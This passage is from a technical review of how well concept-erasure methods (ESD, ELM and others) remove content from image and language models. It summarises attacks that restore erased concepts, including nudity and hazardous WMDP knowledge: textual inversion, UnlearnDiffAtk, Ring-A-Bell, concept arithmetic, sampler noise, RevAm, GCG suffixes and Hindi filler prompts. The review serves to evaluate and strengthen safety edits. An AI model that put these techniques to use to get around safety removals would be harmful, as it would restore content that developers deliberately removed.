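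In support, they showed that vectors learned on erased models also produced the concept in the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two models therefore respond similarly to the same vector, as one would expect if the edit had changed little besides the response to the concept's name. This is weaker evidence that the erased model kept its knowledge, since a vector that itself carried most of the style would also work in both models.

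A pure filter should allow nearly full recovery of every concept, but ESD did not. The recovered fraction was 98% for parachutes and 96% for gas pumps, but 51% for English springer spaniels and 30% for golf balls. The same kind of attack reached 88% and 99% accuracy on golf balls with the two methods that leave the weights alone, so the low recovery under ESD can't be because textual inversion is generally unable to find them. The filter account is therefore roughly right for parachutes, but for some concepts, such as golf balls, ESD seems to change more than the response to the name. Some damage of this kind is unsurprising because, for objects, Pham and colleagues used ESD-u, which edits weights outside the cross-attention layers.

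### Searching over real words

As with language models, an attack limited to real words can supply much less of the concept itself. Three tokens from the 49,408 in the vocabulary of CLIP, the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, carry at most about 47 bits, while the vector of a made-up word can carry up to 12,288. Recovery with real words is therefore better evidence that the knowledge survived erasure, even where the success rate is lower.

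UnlearnDiffAtk, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues introduced in *To Generate or Not?* (2023), uses the erased model as its own classifier. To classify a picture with a diffusion model, one adds noise to the picture and has the model predict that noise under several prompts. The prompt with the smallest prediction error is the best label. The attacker takes a picture that shows the erased concept and searches for the text that gives the erased model the smallest prediction error.

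Strictly, the probability of a label also depends on the errors for all the competing prompts. Those errors do not change when the attacker changes the text, and Zhang and colleagues use an upper bound to drop them. This leaves the denoising error on the target picture, which is the same loss as in Concept Inversion. The two attacks differ in what the attacker may vary. UnlearnDiffAtk puts three to five tokens in front of an ordinary prompt, adjusts their vectors by gradient descent for 40 steps, and maps them back to real tokens. It needs the erased model's weights and a target picture, but no second model. The picture can come from the web or from another version of Stable Diffusion.

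Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, use the original model as a guide instead. Their search minimises

‖ε_original(x, P, t) − ε_erased(x, P*, t)‖²

where P is the prompt that used to produce the concept and P* is the new text. In the numerical example for ESD's target, the original model predicted 0.8 for the concept's name and the edited one −0.4. Prompting4Debugging looks for other tokens that bring the edited model's prediction back to 0.8. One version of the method builds a prompt from scratch, and another inserts new tokens at regular intervals into the old prompt. Both need the weights of both models. Somebody who has the original model has no reason to attack the erased one, so this is a tool for developers who want to check their own work.

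Zhang and colleagues ran both searches on ESD, using prompts from which the unedited model did produce the unwanted content. The erased model still produced nudity for 20.4% of 142 nudity prompts without an attack, 69.7% with Prompting4Debugging and 76.1% with UnlearnDiffAtk. If we take the unedited model's score as 100%, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered 70% of what ESD had removed. In the Van Gogh test, a classifier with 129 styles ranked his style first for 2% of pictures without an attack, 30% with Prompting4Debugging and 32% with UnlearnDiffAtk. It ranked his style in the top three for 16%, 78% and 76%, respectively. The searches are slow, taking 35 minutes per nudity prompt for Prompting4Debugging and 26 for UnlearnDiffAtk on one graphics card.

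The results for objects are only roughly comparable to those of Concept Inversion, because the two teams used different prompts and each trained their own ESD models.

| Object | ESD, no attack | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% | 87% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% | 94% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 28% | 36% | 60% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% | 57% |

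Real words recover every object less often than a free vector does, and the gap is widest for garbage trucks and parachutes. The free vector may supply part of the object, or it may just be easier to optimise. Real words succeed on between about a quarter and three fifths of the prompts, which gives a more cautious lower limit on what survived erasure.

Zhang and colleagues report a control experiment in an appendix that deserves more attention. They added random text to the nudity prompts, allowing 40 tries to match the number of steps in the optimised search. Success rose from 20.4% to 57.8%, so optimisation contributed only about 18 of the 56 points that UnlearnDiffAtk gained. Random text contains no information about nudity, so it is hard to argue that the attack taught the model anything. However, some of the rise may come from trying many times. The success rate was 14% with new starting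 noise and unchanged prompts, but that is an average over tries. The share of prompts that succeeded at least once would be a fairer comparison.

### An attack that never touches the target model

Both of these searches need the erased model's weights. Ring-A-Bell, by Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, needs only a text encoder. The attacker writes pairs of prompts that differ in the concept and in little else, such as a violent and a peaceful version of the same scene. Subtracting the encodings within each pair and averaging the differences gives a direction for the concept:

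ĉ = average of [f(prompt with concept) − f(prompt without it)]

where f is the text encoder. The attacker adds a multiple of ĉ to the encoding of an ordinary prompt. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates candidate texts and keeps the best, then looks for K real tokens whose encoding comes close to the sum. All of this happens offline, so the resulting prompts can be tried on a hosted service that reveals nothing about its model.

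Hsu and colleagues tested Ring-A-Bell against ESD and other methods, using 95 prompts for nudity and 250 for violence. The attack raised the success rate in producing inappropriate pictures by more than 30% for most of the methods. It never uses the target model's weights, so keeping the weights secret does not stop it.

### Adding and subtracting prompts

Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, found a way in that needs neither optimisation nor weights. It relies on the fact that a sampler can follow several prompts at once. For each prompt c, the sampler calculates the pull

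g(c) = α [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

and adds or subtracts the pulls of different prompts. In an unedited model these roughly add up, so that the pull of "sports car" is close to the pull of "car" plus the pull of "fast".

Suppose a developer has erased zebras. The edit should leave cakes alone, and a zebra-shaped cake falls between what the edit should erase and what it should preserve. An attacker can add the pull of a zebra-shaped cake and subtract the pull of a plain cake, which leaves something close to the pull of a zebra.

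Petsiuk and Saenko model the edited pull as a mixture:

g(c) = λ(c) · y + [1 − λ(c)] · g_old(c)

Here g_old is the original pull, y is the pull that the erasure trained for the concept's name, and λ measures how strongly the edit affects the prompt c. They assume that λ is close to 1 at the erased name and decays exponentially with distance from it, because the training loss covers only the name and perhaps a few neighbours.

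In an invented example, the original pulls are 0.6 for a zebra, 0.3 for a cake and 0.9 for a zebra-shaped cake. At η = 1, ESD reverses the zebra's pull, so y = −0.6. If the edit affects the zebra-shaped cake with λ = 0.2 and the plain cake not at all, the edited pull of the zebra-shaped cake is 0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.6. Subtracting the plain cake's 0.3 leaves a pull of 0.3 towards zebras, half the original strength, even though the erased name itself now pushes away from them. Petsiuk and Saenko prove that the result approaches the full original pull as the detour concept moves infinitely far away. Real detours are nearer, and pulls add up only approximately, but an attacker can combine several detours to make up for the loss.

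ESD is open to this attack because its training target relies on the same arithmetic. Guidance treats a concept as a vector that can be added or subtracted, and ESD uses this to calculate a reversed pull for one prompt. Its loss has no term for sums of prompts, which the sampler can still compute. There may also be a shorter route. If training met the target exactly, the pull of the erased name would be −0.6, and subtracting it would push towards the concept at full strength. This remains a prediction, since none of Petsiuk and Saenko's attacks uses it.

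They tested ESD-u on 15 objects and characters, including the ten classes from the earlier experiments. They used CLIP's image encoder to score how well each picture matched the erased word, and counted a picture as a success if its score passed a threshold set by the unedited model's pictures. The attacks raised the success rate severalfold, and in some cases raised it from zero, although ESD-u and Unified Concept Editing withstood them better than Ablating Concepts did at its default setting. On 95 nudity prompts, the attacks on ESD-u and two other methods sometimes produced more nudity than the unedited model, which again received the prompts without additions.

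This is strong evidence that the concept survived erasure. The attack uses no example pictures, and a few English words don't specify what a zebra looks like, so that information has to come from the weights. The scoring is a weakness, because another version of the attack also uses the effect of written text that names the object, and CLIP is known to respond to words written in a picture. This problem doesn't affect the zebra-shaped cake.

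### Newer image models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022. The newer Stable Diffusion 3 and Black Forest Labs' Flux.1 use transformers, the type of network behind language models, and are trained with flow matching. Flow matching mixes a picture d with noise n along a straight line, x = (1 − t)n + td, and trains the network to predict the velocity v = d − n instead of the noise.

Researchers disagree about whether ESD applies to such models. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) leaves ESD out of its Flux experiments because ESD works with predicted noise. But the equation for x gives n = x − tv, so at a given x and t, the difference between two noise predictions is −t times the difference between the velocities. ESD's target can therefore be written with velocities in place of noise, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a loss of this kind in EraseAnything, an erasure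 method made for Flux.

Flux has no separate cross-attention layers, so ESD-x and ESD-u have no exact counterparts on it. *GEM* (2026) notes that the choice of weights and settings for ESD is less established on models like Flux. It trains for between 100 steps for celebrities and 500 for nudity.

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) provide the most informative test in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, because they also attacked the unedited model. They adapted ESD to Flux.1 [dev] and measured the share of 109 nudity prompts that produced nudity.

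| Attack | Unedited Flux | ESD, η = 1 | ESD, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 21.1% | 14.7% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 40.4% | 11.0% | 18.3% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 67.9% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 100.0% | 76.1% | 70.6% |

UnlearnDiffAtk raised the failure rate of ESD at η = 1 from 21.1% to 76.1%, almost the same result as on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The recovered fraction is also the same, at 70%, with the original model's failure rate under attack as the ceiling. Using its failure rate without the attack would give a meaningless 240%. The match is partly luck, since the prompts and models differ, but it gives no sign that the newer architecture protects ESD. Tripling η lowered the recovered fraction only to 66%.

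Jiang and colleagues write that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion perform poorly on Flux. This is true of Ring-A-Bell. They explain that Flux reads its prompts mainly through T5, a text encoder trained on language alone, whose encodings reflect whole sentences more than single words. When they calculated Ring-A-Bell's direction for nudity, the closest words in CLIP's vocabulary were all about nudity, but the closest in T5's included "matter" and "leader". The attack also failed on the unedited Flux, so its failure is not evidence that ESD works. UnlearnDiffAtk still works on Flux, but it takes over 20 minutes per prompt and often produces corrupted pictures. In the rewriting attack, a language model rephrases the request. Its success rate against ESD at η = 1 is within nine points of its rate on the unedited model. Jiang and colleagues had to rebuild this attack from its published description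 because its code was not available.

Results for artistic styles were more mixed. On Flux, UnlearnDiffAtk raised the share of images whose first label was Picasso from 0% to 34%, but raised the share for Van Gogh only from 0% to 2%, compared with 32% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without a score for the unedited Flux, one can't tell whether ESD erased Van Gogh's style better on Flux or whether Flux was worse at imitating it to begin with.

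In other tests on newer models, ESD fails even before an attack. On FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster version, *FlowErase-RL* (2026) counted 602 exposed body parts on the standard benchmark before erasure and 419 after. The paper's attack scores for ESD range from 30% for one prompt attack to 71% for UnlearnDiffAtk, but they are hard to interpret as recovery because ordinary prompts already score 70%. ESD may have removed so little because these experiments used a guidance scale of 1, at which the sampler does not amplify the edit. In *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), ESD erased objects from Flux.1 [dev] three at a time, and average accuracy on them fell from 88% to 23%. Accuracy fell to zero for garbage trucks, gas pumps and parachutes, but only to 68% for bananas, Siamese cats and geese.

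The older attacks also still work. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (October 2026) uses UnlearnDiffAtk and Concept Inversion to test how robustly nudity has been erased, and both succeed more often against ESD than against the paper's own method, which was not designed to resist them.

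## Can an erased image be reached through the generation process itself?

Anyone who runs a diffusion model on their own computer can change the starting noise and the partly denoised latent as well as the prompt. ESD's training gives little protection against such changes because the edited copy produces its own training latents, and once the edit begins to work, those latents move away from the concept. The model therefore gets little training on latents that already contain the beginnings of a church or a parachute.

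### Working backwards from a picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues run the sampler in reverse to find starting noise for a picture of an erased concept. They use a deterministic sampler, which turns each starting noise into exactly one picture. Each reverse step needs the model's prediction for a noisier latent that is not yet known. They therefore use an inversion method called Renoise, which makes a rough guess at that latent and improves it by running the model on the guess. They do this five times at each of 50 steps, and also give the model the picture's caption.

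They applied this to nine erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six concepts, though not every method covered every concept. They measured how closely the new picture matches the old one using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel error. A PSNR of 25 decibels means a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range, and 34 decibels means about 2%.

They also check whether the recovered noise looks like noise that a user might draw at random. For each array, they calculate the negative log likelihood under the normal distribution from which samplers draw. They then measure how far the values for the concept's pictures lie from the values for genuine random noise, using the earth mover's distance (EMD), the average shift needed to turn one distribution into the other. Ordinary photographs from COCO, a public image collection, provide the yardstick:

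relative distance = EMD(concept pictures, random noise) / EMD(ordinary photographs, random noise)

A value near 1 means the concept's pictures come from noise about as plausible as the noise for ordinary photographs. A high value would suggest that erasure had pushed the concept into noise that is unlikely to be sampled.

| Concept | PSNR, ESD | PSNR, unedited model | Relative distance, ESD | Relative distance, unedited model |
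|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.2 | 34.2 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| Van Gogh | 27.3 | 27.6 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| Church | 28.8 | 28.7 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Parachute | 32.5 | 32.5 | 2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Garbage truck | 28.9 | 29.0 | 1.86 | 1.98 |

Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the models retain the erased concepts. This is hard to judge from PSNR, which is almost the same before and after erasure but would probably also be high for a model that had never learned the concept. If the sampler is reversible, nearly every picture can be generated from some starting noise, and PSNR mostly measures how accurately Renoise finds that noise.

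The relative distance has a similar problem. In the unedited model, which can draw all six concepts, it ranges from 0.52 for tench to 2.17 for parachutes. It must therefore depend heavily on the kind of picture inverted, and a low value does not prove memory. Comparing the two models is more useful. ESD changed the distance by at most 0.26, and for three of the six concepts it made the noise slightly more plausible. The edit evidently barely changed how the model maps these pictures to noise.

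Even if a perfectly plausible noise array produces a church, that wouldn't show that the erased model is likely to generate one. The likelihood of a noise array depends only on its energy, so arrays with the same energy are equally likely, and there are far more of them than anyone could sample. A model that produced a church from one starting point in a billion could still pass this test.

As a control, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result on a model with churches erased. The resulting noise had a negative log likelihood of 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact picture. Genuine noise of this size averages about 23,250 with a standard deviation of about 90, so the intact picture is roughly two standard deviations from the average and the shuffled one roughly seven. The reconstruction of the shuffled picture was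 also poor, at 15 decibels. Inversion therefore can't find plausible noise for every array of pixels. Photographs of an unfamiliar object would be a stricter control, because they would still have ordinary surfaces, edges and lighting, whereas shuffled patches look like nothing in the training data.

### Many starting points for one picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues also asked whether a developer could block the concept by finding its starting noise and training the model to draw something else from there. For five pictures of each concept, they repeated the inversion from ten unrelated photographs, adjusting each photograph's latent until it decoded to the target picture and then tracing that latent back to its noise. The resulting noise arrays were far apart, with an average cosine distance of 0.58 for the Van Gogh examples and 0.69 for the tench (0 means the same direction, and 1 means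 unrelated directions). All of them produced images close to the target, though blurrier than before.

In this experiment, ESD made the alternative starting points less plausible for some concepts. The relative distance rose from 4.89 on the unedited model to 6.57 on the ESD model for Van Gogh, and from 2.94 to 4.47 for churches. For nudity it was 0.47 on both models. With only five target pictures per concept, these differences could depend heavily on which pictures were chosen.

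*ErasureBench* (2026) later reported similar results without using captions. With only an empty prompt or the word "image", inversion through the erased models gave recovery rates above 50% for nearly all categories. Like the PSNR results, these rates need a comparison with a model that never learned the category.

### Seven methods under the same probes

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) is a broader study that does not require reproducing a known picture. It tested seven erasure methods on 13 concepts and generated more than 100,000 pictures. The team included Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who had developed ESD, and Minh Pham, Niv Cohen and Chinmay Hegde, who had broken it with Concept Inversion.

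The concepts were ten kinds of object and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Nine of the objects also appear in the earlier experiments, with airliners in place of gas pumps. Besides ESD-x, ESD-u and Unified Concept Editing, Lu and colleagues tested four methods:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It takes 500 pictures of the concept and changes the weights so that the model predicts their noise worse, for 60 steps or, with two of the objects, 10.
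- Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then subtracts 1.75 times the resulting change from the original weights.
- RECE calculates vectors that still evoke the concept and edits the cross-attention weights against them.
- STEREO trains the model against adversarial prompts.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the accuracy for objects that the edit should not have affected.

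| Method | No attack | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Original runs 5 steps | Original runs 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
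| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

ESD-x, which edits only the cross-attention layers, is easier to reverse than ESD-u under every attack. ESD-u damages unrelated objects only slightly more than ESD-x does, so it looks like the better choice, at least for objects.

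Textual inversion recovers the most from ESD-x, but starting the image with the original model recovers the most from ESD-u. An audit that used only prompts would therefore underestimate what the ESD-u models can still generate.

The scores also depend on how the researchers trained and attacked the models. Pham and colleagues' textual inversion reached 60.1% on their own ESD-u models, compared with 31.8% in Lu and colleagues' tests. Lu and colleagues trained ESD for 200 steps, a fifth of the usual number, but at a fairly high learning rate, and they used different settings for textual inversion. It is therefore safer to compare rows within the table than to compare them with results from other papers.

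Gradient ascent and STEREO resist most of the attacks, but their models draw unrelated objects correctly only 52% to 53% of the time, compared with 70% to 71% for ESD. This general damage can't fully explain their low recovery rates. Textual inversion has a recovery rate of 65.9% on ESD-x. If gradient ascent only made the model worse at drawing everything, its recovery rate would be about 48%, but it is 0.6%.

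Gradient ascent has a particular advantage against textual inversion because it increases the model's noise-prediction error on pictures of the concept, while textual inversion searches for a word that reduces that error. Gradient ascent therefore partly trains the model to resist this attack. That resistance doesn't show whether a little retraining would bring the concept back.

### Finishing a picture that the original model began

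In the diffusion completion probe, the original model performs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model does the rest. After 10 steps, the latent is still mostly noise, but it already contains the rough layout of the picture.

The original model supplies that layout, and so some of the recovered concept. Interpreting the probe depends mainly on how much it supplies. Starting from the same kind of latent, ESD-x models finish with a recognisable object in 54.8% of cases, but gradient ascent models do so in only 3.2%. The half-finished latent is therefore not enough by itself, and the model that takes over has to supply most of the detail.

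However, 3.2% may be too low a baseline. Gradient ascent trained those models to denoise pictures of the concept badly, so they may spoil a half-finished image of a church. A model trained without images of churches might spoil it less, and could perhaps complete the towers and windows from what it learned about other buildings. Without such a model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 54.8% reflects knowledge specific to churches.

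Giving the original model five more steps adds 17 points for ESD-x but only about 4 for ESD-u. The ESD-u models evidently disrupt many images even after the original model has started them well. STEREO's score rises from 3.2% to 21.2%, which is unexpected for a method that withstands prompt attacks so well. RECE also does far worse here than under UnlearnDiffAtk.

Like Prompting4Debugging, this probe needs the original model, so it is a test for developers rather than a practical attack.

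### Recovery by adding noise

An attacker can use the noise probe without the original model or a picture of the concept. The attacker keeps the ordinary prompt and changes only the sampler. At each step, a sampler estimates the finished picture and then moves to a slightly less noisy latent. A deterministic sampler reuses the predicted noise for this move, while a random one replaces part of it with fresh noise. One setting controls how much fresh noise is used, with 0 giving the deterministic sampler and 1 the usual random one. Lu and colleagues raised it as high as 1.85, beyond which the pictures became too noisy.

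Their explanation is that a deterministic sampler follows a single path, which the edit has bent away from the concept. Random disturbances can push the latent off that path into a region where the model still generates the concept. They also sketch a proof that added noise gives the concept a probability above zero. But the proof assumes that the erased model still holds traces of the concept, which is the point in dispute. A probability above zero could also be too small to matter.

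The scores need a correction for repeated attempts. For each prompt, Lu and colleagues generated 24 images with different noise settings and used CLIP to select the one that best matched the concept. Without an attack, an ESD-u model succeeds 1.0% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 24 would succeed in 21% of cases (1 − 0.99^24 = 0.21). For ESD-x, which succeeds 3.6% of the time without an attack, the figure would be 59%, well above the probe's 30.7%. Attempts with the same prompt are not independent, so these figures are too high, but they show that selection alone could account for much of the result.

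A comparison in the paper's appendix is better evidence. With the random setting at its ordinary value of 1, the classifier recognised the object in 20.6% of ESD-x pictures and 13.8% of ESD-u pictures. A second standard random sampler gave 20.4% and 13.0%. Lu and colleagues mention CLIP selection only for their own probe. If they did not use it for the standard samplers, most of the recovery for ESD-x came from switching to a common sampler, and the extra noise and repeated attempts together added about 10 points.

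This small change by the attacker supplies almost no information, because random noise contains nothing about churches and choosing one picture out of 24 adds at most 4.6 bits. Its success is therefore among the clearest signs that ESD leaves the concept in the weights, even though it works less often than textual inversion. It also means that tests with a single deterministic sampler can make ESD look considerably more effective than it is.

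### Filling a gap in a picture

For the inpainting probe, Lu and colleagues took pictures of the concept that the original model had generated, covered a square in the middle and had the erased models fill it in. Every erasure method appears to fail, since the classifier recognised the object in 61.7% to 69.1% of the completed pictures, compared with 77.7% when the unedited model filled the gap.

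These numbers are weak evidence about erasure because the classifier saw the whole picture, and the square covers only 19% of it (225 by 225 pixels out of 512 by 512). A church with a blurred patch in the middle still looks like a church, which explains how even gradient ascent could score 61.7%.

Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to score only the filled square, which is a fairer test. The unedited model scored 29.5, ESD-x 26.8, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. ESD-x again kept more of the concept than ESD-u, but ESD-u scored slightly below gradient ascent. The scores vary by about three points from case to case, so the smaller differences mean little.

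### Guiding the latent with a classifier

The published version of the study adds a probe based on the older, classifier-based form of guidance. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the concept in noisy latents and used it to steer the latent at each step.

According to Papernotes' online summary of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, when Lu and colleagues combined this probe with added noise, the recognition rate rose from 47.8% to 73.3% for ESD-x, from 5.8% to 20.3% for STEREO, and from 3.7% to 4.1% for gradient ascent.

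The classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so it could in principle supply what the erased model lacks. The low scores for gradient ascent suggest that the classifier can't produce an image of the object without the model. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one in the completion probe, since gradient ascent may prevent the model from constructing a concept that it otherwise could.

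### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues use their results to distinguish two mechanisms of erasure. The distinction is easiest to see from the distribution that guided sampling roughly follows:

P_guided(x) ∝ P(x) × P(c|x)^α

Guidance-based avoidance changes the factor that expresses how well a picture fits the concept, so the concept's name no longer leads to pictures of it. Those pictures remain about as probable as before under P(x), the distribution without a prompt. Destruction-based removal lowers P(x) for pictures of the concept, so the model becomes less likely to make them under any prompt.

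ESD is designed as an avoidance method, but the trained model could behave differently. Lu and colleagues therefore saved each model at different strengths of erasure and prompted every version with the concept's name.

Under gradient ascent and Task Vector, the pictures got steadily worse and drifted towards a related concept. Under ESD-x and ESD-u, the concept disappeared more suddenly and was replaced by varied pictures, much like those the model makes without a prompt. This is consistent with ESD cutting the link between the name and the concept, and gradient ascent damaging the concept itself. But the experiment tests only responses to the name, which ESD's loss directly controls, so probes that bypass the name are better evidence of what remains of the concept.

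On those probes, the results for ESD-x and Unified Concept Editing are consistent with avoidance, because the concept comes back when noise or a partly generated image brings the latent near it. The results for gradient ascent are largely consistent with destruction.

The other methods are harder to place. Task Vector resists textual inversion and completion, but the Papernotes summary lists it at 30.2% under classifier guidance. STEREO resists almost everything except completion after 10 steps. RECE withstands UnlearnDiffAtk but not textual inversion. ESD-u fits less neatly than ESD-x because textual inversion recovers only about half as much from it, and it often spoils pictures that the original model began. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the division is not absolute and that new methods may need other explanations. Avoidance and destruction may be better seen as two ends of a range,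 with ESD-u some way in from the avoidance end.

The distinction also matters for side effects, because Lu and colleagues found that destruction tends to affect related concepts more. They note that researchers haven't settled what ideal erasure should do to those related concepts. For example, it is unclear whether destroying Van Gogh's style should also degrade Edvard Munch's.

### Learning to steer the sampler

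Rusanovsky and Lu each ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *Revoking Amnesia*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) developed RevAm, an attack for Flux that corrects the model's predictions during generation. They reason that if erasure works by steering the latent away from the concept, an attacker should be able to steer it back.

At each of 28 steps, a small network takes the velocity that Flux predicts as input and outputs two numbers. The first multiplies the velocity's length by between 0.85 and 1.25. The second turns the velocity by up to 0.35 radians, or about 20 degrees, in either direction. The turn is in the plane formed by the velocity and the guidance direction, which is the difference between the erased model's velocities with and without the prompt.

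Steering generation towards the guidance direction strengthens the prompt's effect, and steering it the opposite way weakens or reverses that effect. Against ESD, a reversal would be the more direct attack that Petsiuk and Saenko didn't try. RevAm can find this reversal by trial and error, but the published results don't show how often it does.

The small network learns by reinforcement learning. In each round, it tries corrections to make three pictures for the prompt, and automatic judges, including a nudity detector and a general AI model, score them. Corrections whose pictures score above the average of the three become more likely in the next round. The process runs for at most 15 rounds, or 45 pictures per prompt. It takes 2.4 minutes on one graphics card, compared with more than 30 minutes for UnlearnDiffAtk.

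Gao and colleagues tested RevAm on 109 prompts for nudity and 235 for violence. The table shows how often the models produced the unwanted content.

| Model and concept | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | RevAm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Flux, nudity | 44.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ESD, η = 1, nudity | 21.1% | 76.1% | 95.4% |
| ESD, η = 3, nudity | 14.7% | 70.6% | 91.7% |
| Unedited Flux, violence | 65.5% | 87.2% | 91.5% |
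| ESD, η = 1, violence | 54.9% | 80.9% | 86.8% |
| ESD, η = 3, violence | 58.7% | 84.3% | 89.4% |

RevAm raises the rate for nudity on the unedited model from 44% to 100%, so it doesn't only undo erasure but also produces nudity from prompts that hadn't led to any. With the unedited model's score under attack as the ceiling, the recovered fraction for nudity is 94% at η = 1 and 90% at η = 3. ESD training seems to have changed different weights in these two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of η. For violence, ESD had removed too little for recovery to be informative.

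Repeated attempts may also explain some of RevAm's success. An ESD model that produces nudity on a fifth of the prompts in one attempt would do so on more of them in 45 attempts, even without steering. The main experiments compare RevAm with other attacks, but not with 45 unsteered attempts. An ablation on celebrities erased with another method, EraseAnything, suggests that reinforcement learning does help. The best recognition score within ten rounds averaged 94.3% for the full attack and 77.4% without reinforcement learning.

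However, RevAm can supply little of the picture itself. It sets 56 numbers per picture, two at each step, whereas the starting noise for Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 16,384. The judges steer RevAm towards the concept, but the details still have to come from the erased model.

Gao and colleagues also compared the velocities predicted by ESD and by the unedited Flux for the same prompts and random seeds. The cosine similarity was 0.85 at the first step and 0.52 at the last, which corresponds to angles of 32 and 59 degrees. They take this as evidence that erasure redirects generation and leaves the knowledge intact, but any edit that changes the picture has to change the velocities, so a model that had never learned about nudity would also differ from the original. RevAm's limit of 20 degrees is too small to fully turn the velocity back to its old direction, yet RevAm restores nudity in more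 than 90% of cases, so a small correction seems to be enough.

RevAm was less successful with styles. Against ESD, it raised the share of pictures that a classifier identified as Picasso's from 0% to 36%, and the share with Picasso among the classifier's top three predictions from 10% to 92%. For Van Gogh, the shares rose only from 0% to 6% and from 2% to 28%. UnlearnDiffAtk, a quite different attack, also recovered little of Van Gogh's style from Flux, though again there is no score for the unedited model.

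## Can prompts or probes bring out erased knowledge in a language model?

An attacker can try to recover erased knowledge from a language model without changing its weights, by altering the text before the answer or the activations passed between layers. Unlike a diffusion model, a language model has no starting noise or half-finished image to alter. ELM withstood its developers' own searches for prompts that would bring back the erased knowledge, but another group later recovered most of the score lost to erasure by putting a few paragraphs of unrelated Hindi before each question.

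### The ELM paper's own attacks

Gandikota and colleagues attacked ELM with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used automatic search for jailbreaks. GCG adds a string of arbitrary tokens, called the suffix, to the end of a request. The attacker chooses a target text, usually the opening words of a helpful answer, and the search minimises

loss = −log P(target | request + suffix)

Tokens can't change by small amounts, so GCG uses the gradient only to estimate roughly how much swapping in each token from the vocabulary would lower the loss at each position in the suffix. It then tries some of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

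The suffixes were 20 tokens long, and the requests were WMDP questions without their answer options. GCG found working suffixes for the unedited models within 200 steps, but found none against ELM in more than 5,000. BEAST, a faster attack that builds its suffix with a beam search, also failed. The paper illustrates both results with sample outputs but gives no success rates, so it is unclear how many requests they cover.

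After ELM, linear probes trained to predict the right answer from Zephyr-7B's activations did little better than guessing at every layer, in both biology and cybersecurity. The same was true after RMU.

When models edited with ELM or RMU processed dangerous text, both had activations of unusual size in the early layers. The activations returned to normal by the middle of the network with ELM, but the disturbance lasted through all the later layers with RMU. Gandikota and colleagues take this to mean that ELM changes how the model first processes the concept and leaves later text prediction intact. The pattern would also fit a mechanism in which the early layers detect the subject and divert processing before the later layers retrieve anything.

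### Unrelated text in front of the question

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight erasure methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They rewrote the WMDP biology questions as conversations and as poems, removed the technical terms or replaced them with variables, and translated the questions into about ten languages. They also put filler text in English, Latin or Hindi in front of the unchanged questions.

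The answers were scored in two ways. Output scoring requires the model's next token to be A, B, C or D. Logit scoring compares the model's scores for those four letters and takes the highest, even if the model would have written something else. A model that retains the relevant knowledge but generates off-topic text would fail output scoring but pass logit scoring.

Most of the rewrites had little effect on ELM, but the Hindi filler raised the erased Zephyr's score from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the unedited model. It therefore recovered 75% of the score lost to erasure, or (57.3 − 30.2) / (66.5 − 30.2). The 30.2% is a logit score, used here because the paper's output score for plain questions, 18.3%, is inconsistent with the figures beside it. If 94% of the answers were valid letters and 30.5% of those were right, the output score would be about 29%.

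A second set of results, using only logit scoring, covers five models edited with ELM. Bau Lab released four of them. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the fifth, shown in the last row, for *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The recovered fractions for all models except Zephyr use the ELM paper's scores from before erasure.

| Model edited with ELM | Plain question | English filler | Latin filler | Hindi filler | Recovered fraction, Hindi |
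|---|---|---|---|---|---|
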